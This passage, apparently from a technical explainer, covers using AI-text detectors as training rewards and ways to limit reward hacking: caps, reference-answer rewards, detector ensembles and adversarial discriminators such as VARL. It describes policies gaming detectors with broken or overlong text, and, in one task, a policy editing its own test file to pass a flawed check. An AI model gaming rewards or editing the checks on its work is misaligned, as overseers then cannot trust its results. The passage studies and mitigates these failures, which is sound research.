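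They first trained on each reward alone and noted the reward value at which the evaluation score began to fall, which they call the proxy point. When they trained on both rewards together, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points because the rewards were correlated. A developer who combines a detector with a quality scorer would likewise have to look for the target with both in use.

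The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding both rewards at their proxy points. Its multipliers could become negative, so the policy lost reward for exceeding those points. It beat a weighted sum, although Moskovitz and colleagues used as many runs to tune the weights as to find the proxy points. It also held up better when they trained both methods for three times as long. Targets 10 percent too low gave faster early progress but a lower final score, and targets 10 percent too high pushed the rewards past their useful range.

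The experiment used a small model and only automatic measures of quality. Finding a proxy point requires some measurements of true quality, so with a detector term, people would have to rate outputs from several stages of a trial run.

The multiplier can react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a learned reward model and found that using a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1 left them high for too long after the policy had met its targets, so it clipped them to that range instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that the policy is guaranteed to meet the constraint only on average over training, so the final policy may miss it. The target also applies to an average over outputs, so a policy could reach an average of 0.6 by scoring 1.0 on 60 percent of its outputs and zero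 on the rest.

### Capping the detector term

A simpler way to discourage overshooting is to stop paying for it. The reward becomes

Q + λ × min(H, T),

where T is the score that the detector typically gives to human work of the same kind. A text that already scores T earns nothing by looking more human than people do. Among texts above the cap, only quality affects the reward.

Suppose human answers in the example typically score 0.70 on the detector. With the cap and λ = 1, broken text that the quality scorer wrongly rates 0.95 earns 1.65, only 0.05 more than natural prose. Broken text is rare at the start, and at β = 0.03 this lead is too small to make it common, so it makes up about 0.5 percent of the outputs instead of 99 percent. It would become more common than natural prose only if β fell below about 0.007.

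Experiments with other rewards support limits of this kind. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that lowering the maximum reward reduced reward hacking much as a stronger KL penalty did. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) shows why limits matter more when a reward has several terms. When the reward was a plain sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the policy pursued extremely high harmlessness scores and exploited the helpfulness model's errors even more to keep its helpfulness scores up. Transforming the rewards before adding them eased the problem.

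*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that a plain cap on the entire reward reduced hacking but erased the differences between acceptable and excellent responses, and sometimes gave worse results than no cap. Capping only the detector term preserves those differences, because the quality scorer can still give excellent responses a higher score.

Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, use a smooth cap to train image and video generators on attributes such as an oil-painting style. They set the target T from the scores of real examples, such as actual oil paintings, and replace the raw score R with

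−η × log(1 + exp((T − R)/η)).

Here η sets how gradually the cap takes effect. Far below the target, an extra point of R adds almost a full point of reward. At the target it adds half a point, and at 2η above the target only about 0.12. The transformed reward never exceeds zero. Weng and colleagues report that the method reduced the loss of image quality when training follows the reward's gradient directly.

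GRPO can cancel a smooth cap, because dividing by each group's standard deviation magnifies the small differences in reward that remain near or above the target. Weng and colleagues therefore divide by a scale shared across groups and updated only periodically. A hard cap has this problem only if something else, such as noise in the quality scorer, still gives the outputs different rewards.

The detector also determines whether a cap at the human level has any effect. If a detector gives almost every human text 0.99 or more, the cap is near the top of the scale. In the example, natural prose would still score 0.70 and broken text 0.99, so the incentive to write broken text would remain. A cap is more useful with a detector that scores human work well below the maximum, or with log-odds, which have no maximum.

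### Yes-or-no rewards and reference answers

The right cap may differ from prompt to prompt, so a developer can instead compare each output with a reference answer to the same prompt and give a reward of 1 if the output scores higher and 0 otherwise. This sets a separate target for each prompt, and the reward is the same however far the output exceeds it.

Zhang and colleagues tested both features on empathy rewards. They fine-tuned WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters that gives each reply a single score, on the same preference data as their own empathy judge. WorldPM picked the better reply in 98 percent of test cases, compared with 93 percent for their judge. In reinforcement learning, however, it gave longer replies higher scores, and the policy's replies soon grew to the maximum allowed length. The replies marked as better in the training data were usually longer.

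When WorldPM scored each reply on its own, hacking began after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was the probability that the reply beat a good reference answer, hacking began after about 4,000. Turning that probability into a yes-or-no reward also delayed hacking, though Zhang and colleagues don't say by how much. Neither change eliminated it. A long, empty reply can still beat the reference if the scorer rates longer replies higher. The reward format limits how much reward a reply can gain from this error, but it doesn't correct the error.

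With their own judge, which reasons in words before comparing a reply with the reference, reward rose steadily without a jump in reply length. The judge differs from WorldPM in several ways, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered.

Early in training, every output in a group may fall short of the reference and earn zero, so the policy learns nothing. The reference therefore has to be one the policy can sometimes match. For Echo-N1, Zhang and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that scored 3 out of 5.

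### Quality scorers that prefer machine text

Every method described so far relies on the quality scorer, and some scorers give higher scores to the style that the detector term is meant to remove. Developers train assistants to score well with models of human preference, so such a model may rate an assistant's text above a person's. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) uses these higher ratings to detect AI-written text.

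An existing reward model can serve as a detector without further training if high scores are treated as a sign of machine authorship. One such model separated GPT-4's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.928 on short stories and an average of 0.79 across stories, news and biomedical text. Three other reward models also gave higher scores to machine text than to human text, and in one model family the larger version separated the two more clearly. The gap in scores was smaller for biomedical writing than for essays and stories.

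With such a scorer, moving away from assistant style lowers Q. Suppose it gives the example's assistant prose 0.95 and the natural prose 0.6. In a weighted sum, the natural prose then gets the higher reward only if λ exceeds about 0.54. A gate at 0.7 would do more damage, because the natural prose would fail it and only text that sounds like an assistant would receive the detector term.

Machine text may sometimes deserve its higher score, since a GPT-4 story can be better than an amateur's, but blind comparisons suggest this isn't the whole explanation. A blogger who compared human paragraphs with model rewrites preferred the human version in 90 percent of cases, while a language model judge preferred it in only 5 percent. However, the blogger was the only human reader and recognised some of the human paragraphs.

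*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) provides broader evidence. It combines five collections of judgments about writing quality, four by experts and one by ordinary users, into a benchmark of 4,729 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer agreed with the human choice. The overall figure averages all five collections, including one that the table omits.

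| Scorer | Human against AI | AI drafts and expert edits | Human against human | AI against AI, judged by users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Pangram | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| Reward trained on expert edits | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |

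GPT-4o almost always chose the machine text where experts had chosen the human text. The later reasoning model o3 agreed with the experts much more often, and Skywork agreed with them nine times out of ten. The preference for machine text is therefore common but not universal, and a developer can test a scorer for this preference on a few hundred pairs of human and machine texts before training.

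Pangram agreed with every expert choice when comparing human text with AI text, but was close to chance when both texts had the same origin. All of a policy's outputs have the same origin, so a detector's score provides little information about their quality.

### Rewards trained on expert edits

The reward model in the last row of the table learned from 1,000 machine-written paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them. The two versions of each paragraph have nearly the same content, so their differences show what experts would change, such as clichés and needless explanation. The model learned both to pick the better version and to predict experts' scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Such pairs are well suited to training a policy to write better, because the unedited version is the kind of text the policy produces at the start of training.

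To test the reward, Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models write 100 drafts and produce 20 edited versions of each. Nine experienced writers then ranked the first draft, a random edit and the edit with the highest reward. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers' preferences agreed with the reward in 66 percent of comparisons, and in 72.2 percent when the scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the reward only 55 percent of the time, so a policy that gains a few tenths of a point may not have improved.

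Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that training the reward only on edited machine text did not fully teach it to recognise excellent prose written entirely by humans, so they added 180 paragraphs by published writers. When the prompts contained little detail, the new version gave texts by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and those by language models between 4.8 and 6.6.

Choosing the best of 20 candidates is mild optimisation. It moves the outputs only about 2.0 in KL from the model that wrote the candidates, according to the formula for best-of-n sampling. The optimal policy in the three-kinds example had moved 8.6 when it collapsed into broken text. The writers' rankings support using this reward to select among drafts, but before using it in a long training run, a developer would have to check how it rates the broken text that such a run can produce.

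## Using several detectors together

Caps and quality scorers limit how much reward a policy can get from a detector's error, but the error remains. A second detector can offset it by scoring the same text differently. An output that exploits one detector's error then gains little reward unless it also exploits an error in the other. Machine-learning researchers call such a group of scorers an ensemble.

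### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining reward models, and the same formulas work for detectors. With human-likeness scores H₁ to Hₖ from k detectors, they are:

- mean: (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ) / k
- minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- penalised mean: mean − γ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it grows as the detectors disagree more. The developer chooses γ (gamma), which sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

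In the three-kinds example at β = 0.03, using a single detector led to 94 percent broken text. Suppose a second detector scores assistant prose 0.05, natural prose 0.65 and broken text 0.30. Averaging the two detectors' scores gives 0.675 for natural prose and 0.645 for broken text. Natural prose now has the higher reward and was already 999 times as common as broken text before training, so it makes up more than 99.9 percent of the optimal policy's outputs. Lowering β further would not make broken text common again.

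The next table compares the three formulas, with γ = 0.5. In the last column, the second detector shares the first one's flaw and also gives the broken text a score of 0.99.

| Reward | Natural prose | Broken text | Share of broken text | Share if both detectors have the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 0.70 | 0.99 | 94% | – |
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.04% | 97% |
| Minimum | 0.65 | 0.30 | almost 0% | 99% |
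| Penalised mean | 0.675 | 0.585 | under 0.01% | 97% |

When both detectors share a flaw, every formula for combining their scores does slightly worse than the first detector alone, because the second is slightly stricter with natural prose. Penalizing disagreement doesn't help, because the detectors agree perfectly on the broken text.

The second detector doesn't have to be very accurate. If the reward is the mean of the detectors' scores, natural prose stays more common than the broken text as long as the second detector scores that text below about 0.77. If the reward is the minimum score, the limit is about 0.86.

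### What a bad detector costs

Suppose the developer pairs the reliable second detector with one that gives every text 0.05. The mean halves the differences between texts, which has the same effect as doubling β, but natural prose still gets the highest reward. The minimum is 0.05 for every text, so the policy learns nothing. The penalised mean lowers the reward for natural prose, where the detectors disagree most. The reduction is small at γ = 0.5, but if γ were above about 3.3, natural prose would get a lower reward than assistant prose.

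A detector that gives high scores to bad text causes the opposite problem. Its high score doesn't affect the minimum as long as another detector scores the text correctly. It does raise the mean, and the harm can be large if the developer averages log-odds rather than scores between 0 and 1. For example, if one detector scores a text 0.999999 and the other scores it 0.01, the average log-odds is 4.6, the same as if both had scored it 0.99.

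The detectors also need a common scale. If one usually gives lower scores than the others, its score will almost always be the minimum. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) therefore rescale each scorer using a separate sample of outputs before combining the scores. They warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them.

### Early experiments with reward models

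Coste and colleagues repeated the over-optimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues with open models and replaced the single proxy with five. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold score. Each proxy had 44 million parameters in the main runs, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The proxies learned from the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, they reversed 25 percent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

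They first used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for a single proxy, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum or penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without visibly lowering the final score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the score. An ensemble can therefore allow a much weaker KL penalty, which would help a developer who wants a large change in style.

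In the noisy runs, disagreement among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20 percent when it trained on the penalised mean. This suggests that the policy trained on the plain mean was moving towards outputs that only some of the proxies overrated. Four or five proxies worked better than three, but there was little sign that more would help.

A full ensemble takes a lot of compute to run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and reached gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models. But scoring layers on the same network may also share its errors.

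### Why different pretraining helped

The five proxies of Coste and colleagues all started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether sharing a pretrained model limits an ensemble. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into five reward models per task, giving 25 for each task and size. This let them build ensembles of five reward models from either five different pretraining runs or five fine-tuning runs of a single pretrained model.

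The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores diverged once optimisation had moved the outputs away from that data, especially if their pretraining differed. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time.

For summaries of Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues chose the best of up to 64 candidates and had a larger reward model compare the winner with a summary from the starting model. With the largest reward models and the mean as the combining rule, the results were:

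| Reward used for selection | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning runs, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

A likely explanation is that preference data determine a reward model's scores only for texts like those in the data. For unfamiliar texts, the scores depend on associations learned in pretraining, which reward models with the same pretraining share. Consistent with this, when one reward model chose an output, others with the same pretraining also tended to overrate it, while those with different pretraining gave it lower scores.

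*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found such associations in current reward models. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained models' word probabilities, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Two detectors fine-tuned from different base models may likewise differ in useful ways, even if they are trained on the same labelled texts.

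### Errors that every member shares

Combining reward models with different pretraining did not remove all reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness using an ensemble of five reward models, each from a different pretraining run, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to roughly 50 percent. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which left less to get wrong. All five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these habits, so combining the models made no difference.

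These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, partly because the two studies measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues treated the gold model's score as true quality, so a habit that the gold model scored too highly could never count as hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs themselves and also used a prompted language model that was not trained on the preference data. The prompted model detected more hacking than the larger reward model trained on those data.

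*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what averaging reward models can achieve. When a developer trains on the mean of n reward models drawn from the same source, the optimal policy's true reward approaches what it would be with that source's average reward model as n grows. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. The errors cancel if the average model is correct, but if it is biased, the policy converges on that bias.

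Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation r between two models' errors was 0.39. With k judges, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

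k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

By this measure, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, no number of judges could provide more than about 2.6, and the first five already provide almost 2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7 percent of the time and its best member 84.2 percent.

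How the scores are combined seems to matter less than which scorers are used. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between formulas. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Afrin and Shihab compared six formulas for combining five scorers, using each to choose among 32 answers to a mathematics problem. No formula clearly chose better answers than the plain mean, although ensembles of five chose slightly better answers than single scorers did. Their test was unlikely to detect differences between formulas, because the small model writing the answers was right only 3 percent of the time. The main evidence for the more cautious formulas comes from Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels.

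### A small scorer for a shared blind spot

Text-to-image experiments by Hong and colleagues show that rewards measuring different things can still miss the same fault. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro with two rewards, the preference score HPS and the object detector Grounding DINO, which checks whether the requested objects appear. Training on both gave steadier improvement than training on either alone, but the images were still oversaturated, which HPS encourages, and still contained deformed objects.

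The two rewards could not correct each other on deformities because neither measured them. In the 202 test pairs described earlier, HPS scored the undeformed image higher 108 times, which is close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score 143 times.

Hong and colleagues added a scorer for this fault, called ArtifactReward. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can process images, with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the score. An automatic procedure tunes the question and leaves the model unchanged. In each round, a language model is given cases that were misjudged with the current question and proposes new wordings, and the procedure keeps those that best separate sound images from faulty ones. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending, and includes an instruction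 to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on a benchmark where GPT-4o scores images from 0 to 1. The overall score gives 70 percent of the weight to consistency with the prompt, 20 percent to realism and 10 percent to aesthetics.

| Rewards in training | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added | Overall | Overall with ArtifactReward added |
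|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.359 | 0.380 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.329 | 0.382 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.379 | 0.401 |
| Four rewards (the T2I-R1 recipe) | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.392 | 0.404 |

Adding Grounding DINO to HPS raised realism by 0.03, while adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised it by 0.12. Training with four general rewards together produced less realistic images than training with HPS and ArtifactReward. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO also raised realism in the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, from 0.570 to 0.647. On a second benchmark, the gains were much smaller, such as from 0.985 to 0.993 for the same combination.

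These scores come from automatic judges, and a model trained for longer might learn to exploit ArtifactReward's own errors. Still, the result suggests that developers can do a short training run first, see what goes wrong, and then add a scorer for that fault rather than another general detector.

### Choosing the members

Detectors that work in different ways are the natural first choice. RealGen, for example, pairs a detector for visible flaws with one for pixel traces. For text, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measured how much the errors of an open version of Pangram overlap with those of Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one language model's predictions for that text are to another model.

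On 1.77 million web pages from before 2022, the two detectors' false alarms were independent. Both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But a policy's outputs are all machine-made, so the errors that matter for a reward are the AI texts that both detectors miss. The correlation between the two detectors' misses was 0.27 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another. For the open Pangram model and the commercial Pangram 4, the correlations were higher, at 0.43 and 0.56, probably because the two models share a developer and perhaps training data.

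Even a correlation of 0.27 between two detectors' errors removes much of the protection that the second detector adds against rare errors. Suppose each detector wrongly passes one output in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly pass the same output about once in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.27, both do so about once in 37,000, which is often enough for such outputs to turn up during a training run.

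Adding a detector that works differently also doesn't help if that detector is too weak. Binoculars flagged only 34 percent of texts co-written by people and AI, while the open Pangram model flagged 94 percent. Detectors from different companies can also miss the same kind of text, as GPTZero and Pangram did with base-model text, so a policy that drifted towards such text could raise both scores at once.

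Published correlations are therefore only a starting point, and the developer should measure errors on the policy's own outputs. Readers can rate outputs from a trial run, and the developer can then check how often two detectors both give high scores to outputs that readers rated badly. This is better than counting mistakes about origin, which would treat every good, natural output that both detectors pass as a shared error. The sample should include outputs from late in the run, when the policy has moved furthest from familiar text.

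If the readers misjudge an output, the mistake enters every detector's measured error and makes the detectors look more alike than they are. Afrin and Shihab prove that two sets of ratings with independent mistakes can remove this effect. The developer measures one detector's errors against the first set and another's against the second, then calculates how the two detectors' errors vary together.

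### Why one detector has to stay outside

An ensemble's scores can't be used to detect an error that all its members share. If every detector gives an odd paragraph 0.99, the paragraph may be natural or every detector may be wrong, and the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that adding any amount to an output's assumed quality and subtracting the same amount from every scorer's assumed error leaves all the scores unchanged. Low disagreement is therefore no evidence of safety, and detecting a shared error requires a measurement from outside the ensemble.

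The developer should therefore keep at least one detector out of the reward, even though it would be useful there. At a correlation of 0.39, going from five members to four loses only about a tenth of an independent vote by Kohli's formula. The outside detector should differ from the members as much as they differ from each other. For instance, Pangram 4 would be a poor check on a policy trained against the open Pangram model. On one benchmark, it missed 36 percent of the AI texts that the open model missed, but only 4 percent of those that the open model caught.

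## Retraining the detector during the run

An outside detector can expose an error that all the detectors in the reward share, but it doesn't remove the error. To remove it, a developer can retrain those detectors at regular intervals while the policy trains, using human texts and the policy's latest outputs, with the outputs labelled as machine-made. Researchers call a detector retrained this way a discriminator.

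The fixed detector in the three-kinds example scores broken text 0.99 because its training data contained almost none. That score stays fixed during the run, so the policy can fill its outputs with broken text and keep the full reward. A discriminator is trained on broken text, labelled as machine-written, soon after the policy starts to produce it, so its score for such text falls.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen detector with one that kept learning during the run. They trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, so their detector distinguished GPT-5-Chat's replies from a small model's, rather than human text from machine text. In one run, they trained the detector on the small model's replies, froze it and used its score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the small model was writing replies of up to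 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. When the detector kept learning from the small model's new replies, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Reply length may still have needed monitoring, because the researchers evaluated only saved versions of their models whose replies had an acceptable length.

### From GANs to rewards

The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014), which trained two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The two networks take turns learning. Goodfellow and colleagues compare them to counterfeiters and police, who force each other to improve until nobody can tell the forgeries from real money.

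Their generator learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator, which show how a slight change to each pixel would alter the score. This doesn't work for text, because a word can't change slightly. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only the score of the finished output. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) used a discriminator in this way to train policies that imitate an expert's recorded behaviour. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), the method amounts to minimising the distance between the distributions of the policy's and the expert's behaviour, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a bonus for randomness.

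*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* also explains why a policy shouldn't match the recorded examples exactly. Any finite record leaves out most of what the expert might do, and a policy that matched it exactly would never do any of those things. If the examples were emails, such a policy could only repeat sentences from the sample. A discriminator that relies on general features can give a high score to a sentence that isn't in the sample.

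### The ideal discriminator

Let ρ(y) be the probability that a person gives the answer y to a prompt, and π(y) the probability that the policy does. The discriminator outputs D(y), its estimate of the probability that y is human, and sees equal numbers of human and machine answers. Training maximises the average log-probability of the right label, to which each answer contributes

ρ(y) × log D(y) + π(y) × log(1 − D(y)).

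The derivative with respect to D(y) is ρ(y)/D(y) − π(y)/(1 − D(y)). Setting it to zero gives

D(y) = ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y)).

This is the formula for an ideal fixed detector, with the policy's current distribution in place of the old collection of machine texts. A text's score therefore depends on how often the policy writes it. Suppose people open 5 percent of their emails with "I hope this finds you well" and the policy opens 45 percent of its emails that way. If the discriminator could see only the opening, it would give such an email a score of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.10. The score rises to 0.5 once the policy uses the phrase as often as people do. If the policy's rate drops to 1 percent, the score rises to 0.83, which encourages the policy to use the phrase again, whereas a list of banned phrases would have removed it altogether.

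Suppose that 5 percent of human-written text is in the assistant style, 94.9 percent is good natural prose, and 0.1 percent is broken text. The next table gives the ideal discriminator's scores for the starting policy and the policy that collapsed at β = 0.03.

| Kind of text | Share in human writing | Fixed detector | Discriminator at the start | Discriminator after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
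| Ordinary assistant prose | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Good natural prose | 94.9% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Broken text | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

At the start, even the ideal discriminator gives broken text a high score, because people write it ten times as often as the policy does. The score drops below 0.5 once broken text exceeds 0.1 percent of the policy's outputs.

If the policy matches the human distribution exactly, D is 0.5 for every answer. All the outputs in a GRPO group then get the same score, so the discriminator no longer affects the policy's updates, and the policy can't raise its reward by gaming the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that an exact match is the only optimum of their training objective.

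### What the proof assumes

The proof that training reaches this optimum requires that the generator can represent any distribution and the discriminator any classifier. The discriminator must also reach its ideal form after every change in the generator, and the generator's distribution must change in small steps. Real networks don't meet these conditions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that with neural networks the problem is nonconvex for the generator and nonconcave for the discriminator, so the classical convergence guarantees don't apply.

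The last column of the table shows why small steps matter. Assistant prose scores 1.00 there because the policy has stopped writing it. If the policy trained for long against those frozen scores, it would go back to writing only assistant prose. The next discriminator would then give that prose low scores, and the cycle could repeat. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator that trains too long between discriminator updates can collapse into a few outputs. But if the discriminator gets too far ahead and confidently rejects everything, all outputs score close to zero and the policy learns little from the differences.

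Even a perfect result would only be as good as the human texts. To get better writing, a developer needs either better human texts or a separate measure of quality.

### VARL: correctness times human-likeness

Damani and colleagues combined a discriminator with a measure of quality in a method called VARL, short for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. The reward is

C × D,

where C is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct bug fix that the discriminator scores 0.7 earns 0.7, while a wrong one earns nothing, however human it looks.

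Damani and colleagues chose to reward a correct answer with D, the discriminator's score, rather than a transformation such as its log-odds. With log-odds, a correct answer with a D of 0.2 would earn −1.39, which is less than the 0 a wrong answer earns. With D, every correct answer earns more than 0 and at most 1. When the discriminator is ideal, the average reward equals the share of correct answers times a factor that reaches its maximum of one half when the policy matches the human examples.

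The policy and the discriminator start as separate copies of the same language model, and the discriminator gets an extra layer that outputs D. It trains alone for 20 steps so that its first scores mean something. After that, three rules keep the process stable:

- The discriminator learns only from the policy's correct outputs. Otherwise it could separate people from the policy by spotting wrong answers, which C already handles.
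- Half of its machine examples are recent, and the other half are a random sample of everything correct that the policy has written so far.
- It learns only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80 percent, so it can't get too far ahead.

The stored examples help the discriminator keep detecting tricks the policy used earlier. Suppose broken text has fallen to 0.01 percent of the policy's outputs, after averaging 5 percent over the run. A discriminator trained only on recent outputs would score broken text 0.91, which would reward the policy for producing it again. With the stored half included, the ideal score is about 0.04. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which builds on work by Ye, Dong and colleagues, likewise shows that the discriminator's reward depends on which of the policy's outputs it trains against, and finds that keeping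 comparisons from earlier in the run stabilises the reward. The drawback is that a perfect match no longer scores exactly 0.5, because the old outputs are still in the training data.

Before the discriminator sees an output, a feature map can reduce it to the properties that the developer wants to compare. For bug fixes, the map removes the policy's written reasoning, which the human examples lack. For stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaces the text with a short description of its plot, characters, coherence, style and originality.

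### Results on three tasks

The first task was to fix faulty Python programs from programming competitions, with 22,000 human fixes as training examples. A fix counted as correct if it passed all the tests. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, and its edits were about as small as human edits. A policy trained on the tests alone also became accurate, but it tended to rewrite whole programs, against the instructions in its prompt. A programmer who has to review such a rewrite may find it of little use even if it passes every test.

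Stories have no test of correctness, so C was 1 if a language model preferred the policy's story to a human one. The 25,000 human examples were popular answers to writing prompts on Reddit. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent, as measured by a different judge, GPT-5.5. Training on the original judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories, and about 30 percent were overwritten. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the mix found in human stories.

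The third task tested whether a discriminator can make up for a faulty correctness check. The policy had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, and to return its solution along with the file that tests it. It could therefore earn the reward by editing the test, and it learned to do so when trained on the flawed check alone. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, close to the result of training on a check that the policy couldn't edit. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1 percent. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the policy.

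The examples for this task came from the model o4-mini rather than from people, and one in ten of them cheated. An ideal discriminator penalizes only what the policy does more often than the examples, so it would have allowed cheating at roughly that rate. The policy cheated less than that, which is a good outcome that perfect matching doesn't explain. The stored outputs from around step 30 may be the reason, since they would have kept the score for cheating low.

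Damani and colleagues also trained on the discriminator alone, without C. The bug fixes were small but no more accurate. The stories stayed close to the human mix and won only slightly more often, and the number task had little cheating but no meaningful gain in accuracy. A discriminator can teach a model what is visible in the examples, such as the size of an edit, but it is much harder to learn whether a program works from looking at programs.

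For bug fixes, adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them. In the number task, however, adding them still rewarded the policy for passing the flawed test after the discriminator had detected the cheating. A KL penalty could not replace the discriminator. The cheating rate stayed above 96 percent at all three penalty strengths tested, including zero. A cheating response can reuse most of the starting model's wording, so the penalty for it is small.

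### Superficial cues

When the story discriminator read the full text instead of a description, it relied heavily on length. The policy adjusted the length of its stories and the discriminator adapted, so length swung back and forth while the win rate during training suffered. Length was an easy difference to find, but it gave the policy no information about how to write a better story.

The descriptions solved this problem, but a discriminator can't penalise what its input leaves out. If a policy puts em dashes in every sentence and the description doesn't mention punctuation, the dashes don't lower its reward. A developer who wants to remove such habits has to let the discriminator see some of the wording and punctuation. One option is to show it short passages of equal length, which keep the wording but hide the length of the whole text. The story experiment didn't test this, and passages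 taken out of context would make an incoherent plot harder to notice.

### Adv-GRPO: retraining an image scorer

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen et al., 2025) applies the same principle to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Its method, Adv-GRPO, can use an existing preference model such as PickScore as its initial scorer. During the run, the method compares the average score of the generated images with that of high-quality reference images. If the generated images score higher, it treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the last two layers of the scorer's image network to score the reference images higher.

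| Training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 3) | 21.70 |
| Fixed PickScore | 22.82 |
| Fixed PickScore with a KL penalty | 21.84 |
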